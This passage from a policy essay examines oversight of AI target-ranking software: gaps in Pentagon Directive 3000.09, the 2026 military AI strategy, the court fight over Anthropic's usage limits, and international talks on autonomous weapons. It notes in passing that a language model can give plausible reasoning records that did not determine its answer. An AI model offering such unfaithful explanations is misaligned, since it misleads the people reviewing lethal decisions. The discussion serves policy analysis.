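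Dorsey and Bo's concern that software constrains the human decision also applies to responsibility. If a system has picked the target, estimated the civilian harm and suggested the weapon, the commander approves three judgements that may all rest on the same faulty record.

### What the Pentagon's rules cover

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every attack. The directive also repeats an ethical principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in AI.

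The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It therefore applies to software inside a semi-autonomous weapon that points out possible targets to the operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks plans. On their reading, it does not apply to similar target-suggesting software that an army runs on a separate screen at headquarters.

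Despite that gap, the law of war still binds users of decision-support systems, and the 2020 principles cover all of the Pentagon's AI. But the general principle against unintended bias does not assign responsibility for testing a target-ranking program or authority to forbid its use. The directive, by contrast, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them.

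Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement with an AI-generated target, and to require operators to carefully review each of these targets at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also call for records of the system's reasoning and a mandatory legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare".

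Staff could review every target on a list prepared before a war. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of five stages before the strike would take about 417 hours, or roughly a week for ten people. Staff adding hundreds of targets a day would struggle to do this. Reviewers who share a database would also repeat its mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise in their proposals for buying AI that the value of requiring reasoning records depends on whether those records are faithful. A language model can give a plausible explanation that did not determine its answer.

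Congress has dealt with parts of the problem. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready. The law for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, but it does not require the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support.

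Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, puts more weight on speed. It argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not fully follow its users' intentions. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days.

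The strategy ordered benchmarks for model objectivity and rejected "ideological tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Such benchmarks could expose a model that distorts facts to suit a political view, but they would be unlikely to reveal that a model treats men outdoors as fighters or that a database still lists a clinic as a barracks. To find those errors, testers would need military images and reliable evidence of who and what was there.

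### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The demand for any lawful use led to the conflict with Anthropic. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's reasons for the two exceptions it sought. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon holds that the law and the government should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful operations.

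Officials have also described Anthropic's limits more broadly. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael said the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management could cover much of what Maven does. Anthropic's two exceptions would not, because they allowed a system in which a person approves each target, which is how the military used Claude against Iran. The two accounts may concern different versions of the terms, but only the broader limit would have kept Claude out of most targeting advice.

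The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August the California court rejected the designation made under Title 10, a defence procurement law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called it unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

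The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle.

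The majority also held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought it did, as the California court had held for Title 10. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

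Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before he supplied the reasons. They also warn that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes. The government replies that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court.

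*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, argues that a rehearing seems likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood at that point, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain, and contractors that used them in work for the department risked breaching their contracts.

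Neither outcome would do much to reduce inherited bias. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon could still use another company's model to rank targets, and if the government won, the "any lawful use" clause would not set an acceptable error rate. The court treated a refusal to answer as a danger, which it can be in combat, but a buyer that penalises only refusals would encourage developers to build models that guess.

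### International texts and their force

The broadest international commitments are also the least binding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. The endorsing states say they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also say they should take steps to minimise unintended bias.

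The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. A government could meet the training clause with a one-hour lecture, even though teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation bias only partly reduced their errors. The clause would be more useful if governments published how often trained officers accept errors planted to test them.

Governments have made similar promises at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and thorough testing. The United States and China did not sign. Human Rights Watch criticises the abstract language of "responsibility" in such texts, saying it can obscure states' existing duties under international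 law.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, of December 2025, led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 among governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither the resolution nor the exchanges can bind states. For the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards such as meaningful human control.

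The talks closest to a treaty concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In March 2024 Austria and other states submitted a working paper, *Addressing bias in autonomous weapons*. SIPRI quotes nine governments, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, as sharing the concern that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Ireland has proposed that any future rules include positive obligations on bias. But SIPRI found in its 2025 report that the issue had not appeared in the outcome documents of such meetings.

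The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft that the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, has worked on for years. It stays close to the common definition of an autonomous weapon, so systems that leave the decision to fire to a person fall outside that definition. According to a UN transcript, the experts agreed by consensus in September 2026 on elements for an instrument but did not settle whether it should be binding. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules.

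At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. It also reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the delegates chose "develop" instead.

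Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have a mandate to produce a text, but a state that opposes binding rules can still block them in two years.

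Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would have little effect on Maven and Lavender. It could also encourage militaries to add a quick human approval step to systems that the treaty would otherwise ban.

### New rules, wider policy or existing law

A moratorium on using AI as "the basis for targeting decisions" would remove the danger of biased target recommendations while it lasted, but that phrase is hard to define. For example, if a program translates an intercepted call and an analyst then nominates the caller as a target, states would have to decide whether AI was the basis. Other countries would find it very hard to verify compliance, since a program that ranks targets can run on an ordinary computer inside a headquarters. A moratorium would also remove correct outputs that a commander would have relied on when deciding whether to strike, such as a detection of civilians the staff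 had missed.

The United States could extend Directive 3000.09 much faster, because the defence secretary can change it without a treaty or an act of Congress. A later secretary could reverse the change just as easily, and the directive would not bind other countries' armed forces. Dorsey and Bo want regulators everywhere to look beyond autonomous weapons. That would require each military to adopt its own policy, or many militaries to agree on one.

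Applying existing law better has the advantage that the law already binds everyone. SIPRI recommends that states explain what the duty of constant care requires when they test systems for bias and when users verify targets. But a general duty gives a commander little guidance, and without the army's records, outsiders can seldom judge whether a check was feasible. Some governments may also prefer existing law because it leaves them so much discretion.

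These approaches can work together, and Human Rights Watch supports both clearer use of existing law and new rules where that law falls short. In the case of the clinic that a database still lists as a barracks, a moratorium would remove the software but leave the entry, so an analyst could still make the mistake by hand, as CIA analysts did in Belgrade. An extended directive could require someone to review the nomination and record its source. Existing law already requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the site, and a state could publish an interpretation under which this includes looking at a newer image if one is available.
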